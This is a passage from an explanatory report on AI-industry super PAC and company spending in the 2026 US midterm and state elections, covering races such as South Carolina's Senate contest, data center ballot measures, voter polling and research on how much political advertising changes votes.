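Briceño is certain that the money explains why Pulido got past the primary. A losing candidate's internal poll isn't neutral evidence, and Pulido's campaign didn't answer Wolffe's questions. But her explanation is more convincing than Schroeder's, because outside groups spent about 15 times as much as Pulido did in a race for a state office where most voters probably knew little about either candidate.

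This was less clearly a victory for lighter AI rules. Airbnb is a home-rental company, and Larsen made his money in crypto. Larsen had also just paid for ads in Manhattan that attacked AI over data centers and lost jobs, yet in District 67 he was on the same side as Meta and Google. These donors probably agreed more about keeping union-backed progressives out of Sacramento than about AI.

Heavy spending didn't always work. In Assembly District 12, north of San Francisco, a super PAC funded by two Silicon Valley billionaires spent nearly $4 million supporting a Marin County supervisor. Jackie Elward, a union-backed city councilmember, made the spending an issue in her campaign, as Bores had, and won.

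Meta's California committee also spent about $1.2 million supporting Xavier Becerra, the Democratic nominee for governor. KERA News' *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) reports that Larsen spent millions on local and state races in California. There is much less evidence that AI companies themselves spent heavily on city or county elections.

### Byron Donalds and the Florida governor's race

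Leading the Future endorsed 18 Republicans for state legislatures and spent $800,000 supporting Ty Masterson, who won the Republican primary for governor of Kansas. Its largest promise in a state race was $5 million for Byron Donalds, a Republican congressman running for governor of Florida. At least $3 million from its network went to a state committee in Florida, which suggests that it kept much of that promise.

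Donalds looked like a good choice early in the year. At an event in February, he called opposition to data centers "performative" and said the country should lead. But in June he broke with both Leading the Future and Trump by saying states should take the lead in regulating AI companies. He also announced a federal bill to regulate data centers and signaled support for an AI "bill of rights" that Governor Ron DeSantis had failed to get through the Florida legislature. Public First then ran ads for him as well.

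Donalds had good political reasons to move. *Byron Donalds beats David Jolly, becoming Florida's first Black governor* (Cameron and Commander, 2026) reports that data centers had become a major issue in the race. When the Associated Press called the race, Donalds had 50.1% of the vote to 48.7% for David Jolly, a former Republican congressman running as a Democrat. Trump had carried Florida by 13.1 points two years earlier.

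AI money was a tiny part of the contest, though almost anything might have mattered in a race that close. Payne (2026) reported in *Florida stays red* that Donalds raised over $150 million more than Jolly. The full $5 million would have been about 3% of that gap. Leading the Future helped elect Donalds, but he now disagrees with it about who should write the rules for AI, and as governor he will be able to sign state AI laws.

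### California's chatbot measures

OpenAI used its own money in a California ballot initiative campaign. An initiative lets supporters collect signatures to put a proposed law directly to voters. In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have strengthened protections for children who use AI chatbots. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families about technology, had sponsored the bill. In November its founder, Jim Steyer, filed an initiative to restore those protections.

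OpenAI responded with its own ballot initiative. In California, if voters pass two measures that conflict, the one with more votes prevails. A company can therefore defeat a strict measure by getting more votes for a milder one, which may be easier than persuading people to vote against a child safety measure.

In January 2026, the two sides agreed on a joint measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Several advocacy groups objected in an open letter that it would shield AI companies from liability and weaken age checks. In February, after Common Sense Media met with the critics, the sponsors put the measure on hold and pursued legislation instead, so voters did not get to choose between the original plans.

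OpenAI pledged $10 million to a new group, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition, to support the effort in the legislature. As of April, OpenAI was the coalition's only funder. In March the coalition asked child safety organizations to endorse its priorities, and some of them said they hadn't known how deeply OpenAI was involved. At least two withdrew when they found out. The priorities were fairly uncontroversial, so the poor disclosure looks like an avoidable mistake. It gave groups that would have accepted the policies a reason to distrust them.

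The coalition was created to influence legislation, so the $10 million shouldn't count as spending on candidate races. But it was company money, unlike Greg Brockman's gifts to Leading the Future.

### How state spending compared with federal spending

The AI industry spent at least about $23 million on state and local elections, equal to 29% of the $79 million that AI super PACs spent on congressional races. This total includes California Leads, Meta's spending in Texas and on Becerra, and Leading the Future's known spending in Florida and Kansas. Including Grow California would roughly double the total but would count a lot of crypto money as AI money.

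Companies paid for most of this spending, while the largest donors to the AI super PACs in federal races were investors, executives and engineers. Meta could legally have given to a federal super PAC too. The difference probably arises because a company with data centers to build has specific business before state officials, while an investor with stakes in many AI companies gains more from a single national rule. Meta says it never contributes expecting a return, although it chooses candidates whose positions fit its "public policy views and business interests."

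Candidates backed by AI money in state races also did better in November than those in congressional races. Most of the Republicans whom AI groups backed in close congressional races lost, as Stan reported, in a year when voters turned against their party. Meta and Google avoided that risk in California by backing Democrats in Democratic districts. They also faced much less opposing spending. Outside groups spent $9.2 million to help Pulido, more than Leading the Future spent against Bores, but Briceño had about $500,000 in outside support, compared with at least $17.6 million for Bores.

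## Voter hostility to AI and the November results

AI groups spent money in 11 competitive races for Congress that reporters followed closely. Nine of the ten Republicans they supported lost, and all three Democrats they helped won. The most expensive losing candidate was Darline Graham of South Carolina, backed by Leading the Future. Graham's opponent had coined a nickname based on the AI money. Groups that favor stricter AI rules also lost races. By November the public had come to distrust the industry, and both camps were spending far less than in the spring.

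### What voters told pollsters

Seven in ten Americans opposed building data centers in their own community, according to a Gallup poll cited in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026). Bloomberg cited the same finding in late June. A CNN poll published on 24 September found that over 75% of respondents had fears and concerns about the growth of AI. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October, 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, while 8% said too slowly.

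These polls measured different things. Gallup asked about nearby construction, and many people who object to a huge building near their home have no view on how AI companies should test their models. CNN's figure shows that people were worried about AI, but not that they would base their vote on it. AP-NORC's question comes closest to the dispute between the two networks, since a person who thinks AI is moving too fast probably wants more rules. But the answer doesn't show whether that person wants Congress or the states to write them.

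Politicians were more divided by party than voters were. Newsweek scored every member of Congress on AI policy from one (skeptic) to five (booster). Overall scores were mixed in both parties, but on data centers Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97, Rouhandeh reported. Voters angry about a data center therefore had an obvious party to vote for, unlike voters who cared about safety plans for frontier models.

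### Electricity bills, jobs and tax breaks

Voters were worried about AI's effect on energy costs and jobs before most of the advertising ran. Bloomberg Government reported in February, as Leading the Future was starting operations, that these worries were growing.

Electricity costs made AI a local issue. A large data center can require expensive upgrades to the power grid. If the utility spreads that cost over all its customers, households pay for equipment that mainly serves one company. Senator Jon Husted's bill in Ohio was meant to protect families and small businesses from these costs. Voters can see the costs on their monthly electricity bills, unlike the catastrophic risks that the state safety laws address.

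Supporters of data centers could point to construction jobs, investment and property tax revenue. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists these benefits alongside the objections, which also included water use, noise and land use. The promise of jobs was awkward for the industry because many of the same voters feared that the AI running in these data centers would put people out of work.

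In Texas, the argument was also about taxes. James Talarico, the Democrat who won the Senate race, wanted to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centers. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Governor Greg Abbott, had called on him to impose a moratorium until the legislature could act. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) quotes an organizer in El Paso who said rural voters had connected the tax break with school closures. The article is an opinion piece and is better evidence of what the candidates talked about than of why they won.

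Some candidates went further and attacked the AI money itself. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, had sponsored an AI transparency bill that the White House pressed him to drop. Axios reported that he campaigned against AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money and won his June race for the state Senate. Such attacks are easy to make because the spending appears in public filings and the rival can't send the money back, as David Cook found in Texas when he told Meta to stop.

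Groups skeptical of AI also began attacking candidates. By late October they had spent about $9 million against Republicans and less than $1 million against Democrats, according to Rouhandeh, and Husted was their biggest target. These totals should be treated as approximate. Rouhandeh also reports that only two candidates received more than $1 million in support from skeptic groups. Alex Bores can't be one of the two, so the count may cover only candidates who were still running.

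### The money slowed down

In July, the AI groups appeared to be saving their money for the autumn. Leading the Future had $31 million, and Axios wrote that the biggest spending might be still to come.

The two main networks, Leading the Future and Public First, spent $50.7 million on primaries but only $8.5 million, or 14% of their combined total, on the general election by late October, according to The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026). Leading the Future spent about $7.4 million of the $8.5 million, and Public First spent only about $1.1 million.

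Most of the general election money also went to races that weren't close. Sledge found that contested general election races had received 5% of the AI groups' direct spending. If the 5% is a share of the two networks' $59.2 million, it comes to about $3 million, roughly a seventh of what they spent on Bores's primary.

There are at least three plausible explanations.

The first is fear of a backlash. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout." *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) noted that Leading the Future had been campaigning against candidates who wanted data center moratoriums. In Ohio, 71% of people supported a temporary ban on new data centers in an October poll by Bowling Green State University. An ad from Leading the Future could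 easily have hurt the candidate it was supposed to help.

A second possibility is that the groups had always meant to concentrate on primaries, where their money had more effect. Sledge himself suggested a version of this on The Intercept's podcast, saying the aim might just be to "buy themselves a few friends in Congress" who could block regulation. If so, the groups had no particular reason to care about contested seats in November.

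The groups may also have been saving money for later, as the crypto super PAC Fairshake did after the 2024 election. Unspent money still has some value, because members of Congress know it could pay for ads in the next primary.

The primary plan explains the low percentage fairly well, especially since one Manhattan race made up 42% of the networks' primary spending. It doesn't explain why Leading the Future still had $34 million across its network on 26 October, eight days before the election. Fear of backlash would explain that, but the network also spent millions in South Carolina on a candidate who openly supported data centers. In mid-October it began running ads through Building the Future, a super PAC set up to help candidates with that position. If the network had feared backlash, it would probably have chosen another subject. The most likely explanation is some mixture of the two,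 in which the network avoided most contested races because the risk was high and the benefit for AI policy was small.

The network had enough money to spend much more in October, since it finished the election with just over $20 million even without Greg Brockman's second $25 million. Brockman's decision not to give that money left the network with less than it had planned, and hostility to AI money had reached his own company by then. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal Slack messages to describe how staff pressure led to the decision.

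Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, according to WIRED figures that Stan reported. That is only $2.6 million more than it had spent by 26 October, yet its cash fell by about $14 million. Either the network moved some $11 million elsewhere in the last days of the campaign, for example to state committees or issue advertising, or the two cash figures cover different sets of accounts. The second explanation seems more likely, because the network had several committees and reporters didn't always add up the same ones.

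### Altman's verdict

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Politico about a month before the election that AI companies' spending on midterm candidates clearly wasn't working. InoSMI published the interview in Russian translation as *Полное отсутствие понимания* (2026).

Altman said he understood why people felt so negative about AI, and he didn't think political money would improve their view of it. He was not talking about how many seats the industry's groups would win. He wanted the industry to solve the problems that worried people, and thought many of its representatives had failed to understand the situation. He also tried to distance OpenAI from the investors who were paying to block strict rules, including those behind Leading the Future.

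Altman had good reason to want that distance, because OpenAI's president was one of the network's largest donors while the company's lobbyists were increasingly supporting new safety requirements. His test is slightly unfair to the candidate ads, since most never mentioned AI and an ad about a congresswoman's fight with drug companies can't improve opinions of data centers. But it is a fair measure of the network's issue campaigns, such as the $10 million one for preemption, and the autumn polls give no sign that those campaigns had won the public over.

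### South Carolina's Senate race

The clearest case of AI money becoming a campaign issue was the Senate race in South Carolina, a state Republicans had expected to hold. Darline Graham took over the seat of her late brother, Lindsey Graham, in July 2026. She then won the Republican nomination in a runoff, with help from American Mission, the Republican arm of Leading the Future. Her Democratic opponent was Annie Andrews, a doctor.

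Graham had been in the Senate for only a few months and had almost no record on AI. Rouhandeh saw the spending on her as a sign that the industry was desperate to keep allies, not as a reward for anything she had done. But the timing suggests a more ordinary calculation, because the network began spending in the runoff, when the Republican nominee looked very likely to win a six-year term. At first this resembled its spending in safe Texas districts, but the network continued after the seat became competitive.

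Published totals for the AI money range from $4.1 million to $4.8 million:

| Source | Date | AI money for Graham |
|---|---|---|
| Rouhandeh | 30 October | $4.5 million |
| White | 4 November | Nearly $4.1 million |
| Sataua | 4 November | $4,801,981 |

The last figure, from Sataua's *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (2026), is the best of the three because she names the committees it covers, American Mission and Building the Future. Rouhandeh used filings available before the final days. White's lower figure is harder to explain, since Sataua took hers from White's tracker and published on the same day. The $700,000 difference is probably spending by Building the Future that White left out, or late purchases added to the tracker after she wrote her article. Even $4.8 million may be slightly low, since Citation Needed's count through election day put spending on Graham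 and the anti-Bores campaign at 36% of the network's $37.6 million, which implies a little over $5 million for Graham.

After Graham said in an August debate, "We need to build data centers," her opponent, Andrews, started calling her "Data Center Darline," set up a website under that name and repeated the phrase at campaign events. Government That Works PAC, which supported Democratic Senate candidates, used the nickname in an ad. The narrator said that data centers were "bankrolling her campaign" so that they would face no regulations.

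That was an exaggeration. The super PACs spent the money independently, and most of it originally came from two venture capitalists and the Brockmans, who wanted light federal rules rather than none. The nickname was reasonable, given what Graham had said and what Building the Future was for. But Rouhandeh describes Government That Works as a "dark money group," so voters could find out more about who was paying to help Graham than about who was paying to attack her for it.

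A New York Times/Siena poll published on 28 October had Andrews and Graham tied at 48%. President Trump held a rally with Graham in Rock Hill the next day. Andrews won 51.1% to 46.7%.

Graham lost despite the AI money, which made one of Andrews's arguments easier to prove. The money may have caused his defeat, if the nickname swayed more voters than several million dollars of friendly advertising did. But Andrews could have used the same nickname because of the debate answer alone, and AI wasn't her only subject. She told Newsweek that people wanted a senator who would lower their costs, end the war, fix health care and stand up to data centers and special interests.

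### The other competitive races

The table covers the other close congressional races in which AI groups had a clear favorite. Its figures come from White and Sataua. The vote shares are from the count on 4 November, before states certified their results.

| Race | Group and its position | Amount | Result for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado 8 | Public First, against Gabe Evans (R) | $600,000 | Won: Manny Rutinel (D) unseated Evans |
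| Colorado 8 | You Can Push Back, for Rutinel | $977,000, in the primary | Won |
| North Carolina 1 | Leading the Future, for Laurie Buckhout (R) | $509,000, in the primary | Lost to Don Davis (D), 46.8–50.1 |
| North Carolina 1 | Guardrails Alliance, against Buckhout | $612,000 | Won |
| Alabama 2 | Public First, for Rhett Marques (R) | $960,000, in the primary | Lost to Shomari Figures (D) |
| Montana 1 | Leading the Future, for Aaron Flint (R) | $590,000 | Lost to Sam Forstag (D), 45.7–51.5 |
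| Florida 25 | Leading the Future, for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $260,000 | Won, 51.5–46.4 |
| Florida 25 | Public First, for Scott Singer (R) | $857,000 | Lost to Moskowitz |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First, for Pete Ricketts (R) | $274,000 | Won against Dan Osborn (independent), 50.3–43.7 |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, for Mike Rogers (R) | Just over $1 million | Lost to Abdul El-Sayed (D) |
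| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, for Susan Collins (R) | $810,000 | Lost to Troy Jackson (D) |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, for Ashley Hinson (R) | $171,000 | Lost to Josh Turek (D) |
| Kansas Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, for Roger Marshall (R) | $81,000 | Lost to Adam Hamilton (D) |

The Associated Press had not called the Montana race by that morning, but Flint had conceded. Arizona's 1st District was still too close to call.

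Including South Carolina, Leading the Future spent about $6.2 million on candidates in these races, and 4% of it went to a winner. About a third of Public First's $2.7 million was spent on the winning side. These figures don't measure the effect of the general election ads, because much of the money, including what the networks spent on Buckhout and Marques, had gone to primaries months earlier.

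Florida's 25th District was the only one of these races in which the two main networks backed opposing candidates. Leading the Future, which wanted lighter AI rules, supported the Democratic incumbent, Moskowitz, while Public First spent more than three times as much on his Republican challenger. Polling on AI might have suggested the opposite party alignment. Moskowitz won by five points, but a Democratic incumbent had a large advantage in 2026 regardless of who paid for the ads, so the result is weak evidence of which network's ads were better.

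Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group outside the two networks, lost all four of its Senate races. In Kansas, it tried to deal with the public mood with an ad that, according to White, praised AI and told viewers that Senator Bernie Sanders, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and others like them wanted to regulate the technology for their own advantage. The ad was one of the few in the general election to make an argument about AI rules, and it presented them as a choice between parties. That was a poor choice to offer in November 2026, when a Democrat could win a Senate seat in Kansas. But the group put only $81,000 behind the ad, so the spending can't have mattered much either way.

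Groups that favor stricter AI rules had their best result in Colorado, where Rutinel beat Evans, a sitting Republican. Chris Larsen's You Can Push Back had helped Rutinel win his primary, and Public First attacked Evans. White noted that the other AI super PACs probably didn't see the result as a shared victory.

### The votes on data centers

Communities in ten states also voted that day on 41 local measures about data centers. The side that wanted to restrict or ban data centers won 40 of them. Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven.

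The measures varied a lot in strength. Trapnell reports that voters in the Ohio communities of Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned only data centers using more than 25 megawatts of power. Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua approved outright bans. In Illinois, some votes were on moratoriums or restrictions, and others were advisory.

Voters' reasons were much the same as in the congressional campaigns. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, mentions electricity costs, land use and local control. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, adds pollution, which Black environmental organizers had fought for years before AI super PACs existed.

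The 40-to-1 result is weaker evidence of national opinion than it looks, because the places that voted weren't a random sample. A measure usually reaches the ballot because residents are already organized against a project, and towns that welcome data centers have little reason to hold a vote. More than half of the measures were in one state, which already had over 200 data centers. The Gallup and Ohio polls are better guides to what people think in general, but the local votes show that opponents also turned out and voted for bans when they had the chance.

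These votes also affected the industry more immediately than most of the congressional races did. A ban in Piqua can stop a building there, while a new House member has one vote out of 435 on a bill that may never reach the floor. But none of the 41 measures decided who should regulate AI models, so neither network can count them as votes for or against its position on preemption.

The results encouraged Democrats in Washington. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts said that technology executives would have to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*).

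### How the night was interpreted

Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts," Stan reported. That description is fair for South Carolina but less convincing for the whole election, because Public First's own Republicans lost in Alabama and Florida, the latter to a Democrat supported by Leading the Future. Voters who rejected Marques can't have been voting against lighter AI rules, since the network favoring stricter rules had paid to get him nominated.

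WIRED drew the more modest conclusion that Leading the Future hadn't really affected the midterms. The network spent $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats that its candidates would have won anyway. This conclusion seems right for November, but it leaves out what the network did in the primaries, when it had more chance of making a difference.

White judged the crypto and AI groups together, and more harshly. By her count, the side they backed lost nine of the 12 competitive races that had been called by the morning after. She put the money behind the losing side at $74.7 million, but about $64 million of that was crypto spending against Sherrod Brown in Ohio, so the race count is more relevant to AI. In her later review, White wrote that the two industries' super PACs had won all the races they were always going to win, while most of their money in competitive races had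 backed the losing side.

Both of these judgments hold up better than Public First's, because they separate races the money could have affected from races it couldn't.

### How much the Democratic wave explains

Party explains these results much better than AI money does. In the 11 races, counting South Carolina, the Republicans the groups helped won one and lost nine, while the Democrats they helped won all three. Which AI camp was paying made no visible difference. The one Republican who won, Ricketts, was also the only one of the ten whose main opponent wasn't a Democrat, and crypto groups had spent $13.5 million attacking that opponent.

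Republicans without AI money did badly as well. Ken Paxton lost the Texas Senate race and Bryan Steil lost his House seat in Wisconsin. White lists crypto spending for both but no AI spending. Even where a Republican won, the margin could shrink. Byron Donalds's margin in the Florida governor's race was almost 12 points smaller than Trump's there two years earlier. A swing that large is enough to defeat candidates in many seats that had looked safe in the spring, and a few hundred thousand dollars of advertising could hardly have prevented it.

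The AI groups' spending was also small compared with the more than $4 billion spent on advertising in House and Senate races, according to figures cited by The Intercept. AI super PACs spent $79 million over the whole cycle, equal to about 2% of that amount. Voters in most states would have seen far more ads from parties and candidates than from AI groups.

Most of these Republicans would probably have lost without AI money, so their losses aren't good evidence that the money is useless or that it hurts candidates. The networks can fairly be criticized for choosing them, though. Outside Manhattan, the networks favored Republicans, which made losses more likely when the country turned against the party.

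Anger about AI was part of the wave, however, so the wave isn't a completely separate explanation. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, argues that opposition to data centers helped Democrats win. Democratic candidates in Texas, Ohio and South Carolina clearly expected it to help, and the gap between the parties on data centers gave angry voters a reason to choose them. But the same voters were also unhappy about prices, health care and a war, and election results alone can't show how many would have voted differently if data centers had never come up. If the number was large, the industry's main problem in November was its own unpopularity, which spending more on candidates would not have fixed.

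## Did the money change votes or lawmakers' conduct?

AI groups' ads may have changed the winner in a few very close primaries, but research on political advertising suggests that they moved most races by only a point or two. The prospect of ads can also change what politicians do, even in states where a group spends nothing, but there is little sign that fear of the groups stopped legislators from regulating AI in 2026.

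Wins and losses don't show whether the money changed votes or lawmakers' conduct. The AI groups mostly backed favorites, who would usually have won anyway, and in November a national swing to the Democrats affected every race. Several industries also backed the same candidates. Moore (2026), in *Crypto, AI, and AIPAC Super PACs Are Spending in Lockstep Against Progressives*, reported that all three kinds of super PAC were backing centrists in Democratic primaries across the country. All three helped Melissa Bean of Illinois, according to Barton (2026) in *Illinois’ Democratic Primaries*, an analysis for the reform group Unite America. Her victory doesn't show which of them mattered, if any did.

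Losses are just as hard to interpret, because a group may spend most on a candidate who is in trouble, and that candidate might have lost by more without the help. Citizens Union (2025), a New York civic group, found that outside groups spent $46 million on the city's 2025 primaries, but their candidates lost most of the competitive races. *More than $30M in outside spending shaped Illinois primaries*, by Olander and Sheridan, reported that outside groups spent nearly $33 million on four House primaries in Illinois in March 2026, with mixed results.

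### What ads do in general elections

In the broadest study of television ads, *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (2022), Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw examined more than 4,500 races from 2000 to 2018. They counted how many more ads one party's candidate had than the other's in each county during the last two months of the campaign. Campaigns often advertise where they expect to do well, which can make ads look more effective than they are. To address this, the researchers compared neighboring counties in the same state that receive different cities' television stations. Voters in these counties are much alike but see different numbers of ads. The table combines results from this method and a second one that used all counties.

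| Office | Gain in vote share from 100 more ads than the opponent |
|---|---|
| President | 0.02–0.03 points |
| US Senate | 0.04–0.06 points |
| Governor | 0.06–0.09 points |
| US House | 0.08–0.09 points |
| State attorney general | 0.19–0.26 points |
| State treasurer | 0.34–0.35 points |

Ads had larger effects in races where voters knew less about the candidates. In surveys, 15% of people couldn't place the presidential candidates on a scale from liberal to conservative, while 47% couldn't place the House candidates. The ads seemed to change people's opinions of candidates, not which party's supporters turned out. Their effects also faded quickly, and ads that ran in the summer had no effect on the November vote. So the money AI groups spent on Laurie Buckhout and Rhett Marques in their spring primaries probably didn't help them in the general election, which both lost.

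Kalla and Broockman were more skeptical in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2017). They pooled 40 earlier field experiments and added nine of their own. Most of these compared voters a campaign had contacted with similar voters it had not. Their best guess was that contact in the last two months of a general election persuades about 1 voter in 800, and their most optimistic estimate was 1 in 175. One in 800 is 0.13 points, roughly what Sides and colleagues' figures imply for 140 extra ads in a House race. The two studies' results therefore differ less than their conclusions suggest, although most of the experiments tested mail, phone calls and home visits instead of television.

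Showing people an ad directly also has little effect. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, reports 59 experiments on 34,000 people during the 2016 presidential campaign. The researchers randomly assigned people to watch real campaign ads or a car insurance ad, then asked how they planned to vote. The campaign ads moved vote intentions by an average of 0.7 points, too little to distinguish from zero. The researchers also looked for types of ads or voters with a much larger effect and found none.

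The evidence on online ads is no more encouraging for donors. For *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) removed political ads from some users' feeds for the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election. Among about 63,000 participants, they found no detectable effect on turnout or on opinions of the candidates. But 46% of the presidential ads that Facebook users saw asked for donations, and most voters already had firm views of Donald Trump and Joe Biden. Online ads could do more for an unknown House candidate, though Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) found only a small effect on vote share when they tested digital ads in randomly chosen precincts.

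Outside groups appear to face the same limits. Kenkel and Meisels write that studies of outside spending on congressional races have generally found limited effects. But Lynn Vavreck, a co-author of two of the studies above, told The New Republic that "small does not mean inconsequential, especially in a close race."

### Why primaries may be different

Kalla and Broockman argue that campaigns persuade so few people in general elections mainly because most people vote by party and have already learned from the news whatever else they care to know. Party labels don't help voters choose between candidates in a primary, so ads can have more influence.

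But their evidence for this is thin. They pooled seven estimates from primaries and found that contact moved the vote by 4.5 points, with a plausible range from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 10.4. Three of the seven come from one study of phone calls and home visits, and their effects of 18 to 42 points are too large to believe. The two most precise estimates are 1.4 points for mail and 0.4 for automated calls. None of the seven estimates is for television.

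Research suggests that ads affect vote share in presidential primaries about as much as other studies have found they do in general elections. Bird and Peress (2025), in *Estimating the persuasive effects of advertising in presidential primary elections*, used surveys of more than 800,000 people from 2000 to 2016 to study ads that candidates had aimed at one state but that also reached viewers in a neighboring state with no primary coming up. Campaigns hadn't chosen those viewers, which made it easier to isolate the effect of the ads.

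Coppock and colleagues didn't find stronger effects in primaries either. General election ads changed how much people liked a candidate by 0.123 points more on a five-point scale than primary ads did, according to *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*, but the difference could easily be chance. They asked how people would vote in November, so the experiments don't show whether the ads changed anyone's choice in a primary.

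Presidential candidates are also well known by the time they advertise, while many voters in an open House primary have barely heard of anyone on the ballot. Each ad probably has more effect in such a primary than in a House general election, but none of these studies shows how much more. Barton reports that candidates backed by ideological super PACs now defeat incumbents with establishment support about four times as often as they used to. That doesn't settle the question, because the groups may have become better at finding weak incumbents.

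A clearer advantage of primaries is that one group can dominate the advertising. The parties' main super PACs rarely spend much before the general election, according to Axios' *How AI, crypto and AIPAC are ending political careers* (2026). In the Texas congressional runoffs, The Texas Tribune (2026) found that outside groups paid for 89% of the $4.6 million spent on TV, radio and digital ads, up from 29% in 2020. In Montana's Democratic Senate primary, neither candidate had bought any TV or digital ads in the days before the vote, NOTUS reported. Two super PACs had paid for almost all of the more than $2 million in advertising.

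Attacks in a crowded primary can also backfire. Bird and Peress found that only candidates high in the polls lost support when rivals attacked them. Candidates low in the polls usually gained support, apparently because an attack made them look like serious contenders. If the same holds for House races, Leading the Future's early ads may have helped Alex Bores, who was polling around 10% that winter, and its later ones may have hurt him. Attacks can also bring news coverage, which affects House results about as much as ads do, according to research by Barari and a co-author.

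### How many votes an AI group might have moved

Suppose a super PAC supports one of two serious candidates in a House primary. This estimate uses the published effect for general elections and makes several assumptions:

- 60,000 people vote.
- The candidate ends up with 1,000 more TV ads than the opponent over the last two months. This is a big advantage, since the average county in Sides and colleagues' data saw about 450 ads for the Democratic House candidate. But it is realistic where outside groups buy most of the ads.
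- Every 100 extra ads add 0.09 points to the candidate's vote share, and the thousandth ad works as well as the first.
- The typical winning margin is 10 points, or 6,000 votes.

The extra ads then add 10 × 0.09 = 0.9 points, which is 540 votes. Each voter who switches also takes a vote away from the opponent, so the margin changes by 1,080 votes, or 1.8 points. That is less than a fifth of the typical margin.

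The table repeats the calculation for stronger ads. Its last column assumes that without the ads the candidate was equally likely to finish anywhere from 20 points behind to 20 points ahead, which makes the average margin 10 points.

| Effect of each ad | Voters who switch | Change in margin | Chance of turning a loss into a win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in a general election | 540 | 1.8 points | 4.5% |
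| Twice as large | 1,080 | 3.6 points | 9% |
| Five times as large | 2,700 | 9 points | 22.5% |

The bottom row overstates the ads' likely effect. It matches Kalla and Broockman's 4.5-point estimate for primaries, which the three implausible results pushed up. Ads are also less likely to change the result for favorites, who were most of the candidates the AI groups supported, and a few hundred thousand dollars won't always buy 1,000 extra airings. Across all their congressional primaries, the groups' ads probably changed a handful of results at most.

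Valerie Foushee's primary in North Carolina, where Public First supported her, is the most likely of these. Her margin of just over 1,000 votes was about the same as the change in the top row. In Manhattan, outside spending was roughly even, counting the attacks on Bores as help for Micah Lasher, so this method predicts almost no net effect.

Low turnout helps television advertisers less than it seems. An ad costs the same and reaches the same households however many of them vote, so 1,000 extra airings change the margin by 1.8 points whether 60,000 people vote or 300,000. Low turnout helps more with mail and text messages, which a group can limit to likely primary voters.

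Cost-per-vote estimates can also mislead. The Cato Institute cites research finding that television ads bring in 6 votes per $1,000, which would give a $500,000 campaign 3,000 votes. That rate is close to what other researchers have found for presidential elections, in which every voter who sees the ad can vote for the candidate. In a House primary, many viewers live in another district or can't vote in that party's contest.

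### The argument that money scares politicians

A super PAC may influence legislators without moving many votes. Molly White told Michigan Public before the Manhattan primary that whichever side won would use its victories "as sort of a threat towards other candidates." Robert Peters, the Illinois state senator who lost a House primary in March, told Birnbaum and Allison that AI money "creates a chilling effect down-ballot," because state and local politicians see what billionaires are willing to spend. Barton added that even candidates who beat these groups know the groups could pay for a challenger next time.

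This fear can be rational even if the ads are weak. Politicians don't know in advance whether their next race will be close, and answering an attack takes money and time. A legislator who cares only a little about AI can easily avoid the risk by sponsoring some other bill.

But the risk of an attack was small in 2026. Leading the Future attacked essentially one federal candidate, Bores, and spent the rest of its money for federal races supporting candidates. Other legislators could also draw mixed lessons from his case, because he lost only narrowly and other groups spent more than twice as much to help him.

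### What lawmakers did

Votes in Illinois suggest that AI money did not have a strong chilling effect on lawmakers. AI and crypto groups spent heavily on the state's primaries on 17 March, so such an effect should have appeared there. Two months later, the Illinois senate passed the state's AI safety bill 52–5, with Peters among the supporters, and the house then passed it unanimously.

In June, while Leading the Future was paying for the last of its ads against Bores, New York's legislature approved a one-year moratorium on new data centers, Birnbaum and Allison reported. The measure still needed Governor Kathy Hochul's signature, but fear of AI investors clearly hadn't stopped the legislators who voted for it from opposing construction that the industry badly wanted.

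These votes are good evidence that the money didn't deter lawmakers in general from supporting AI regulation, but they can't rule out a narrower effect. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, and no super PAC can attack 52 senators at once. The risk falls mostly on the legislator who writes a bill, who might leave out the strictest parts or decide not to write it at all, and nobody can count the bills that were never written.

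The New York safety law is the strongest example of a bill that election money may have weakened. Hochul weakened it soon after Leading the Future targeted Bores, and CNBC reported that the network opposed him largely because he had pushed for a stronger version. But her changes to the reporting rules and penalties also brought the law closer to California's, which she could have wanted for reasons unrelated to the money.

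Lobbying is an even more likely explanation for weaker bills, because lobbyists, unlike television ads, can suggest new wording for a clause. OpenAI, Meta, Google's parent company Alphabet and the chipmaker Nvidia spent $50.9 million on lobbying Congress in 2025, according to an analysis by the watchdog group Issue One that Michigan Public cited.

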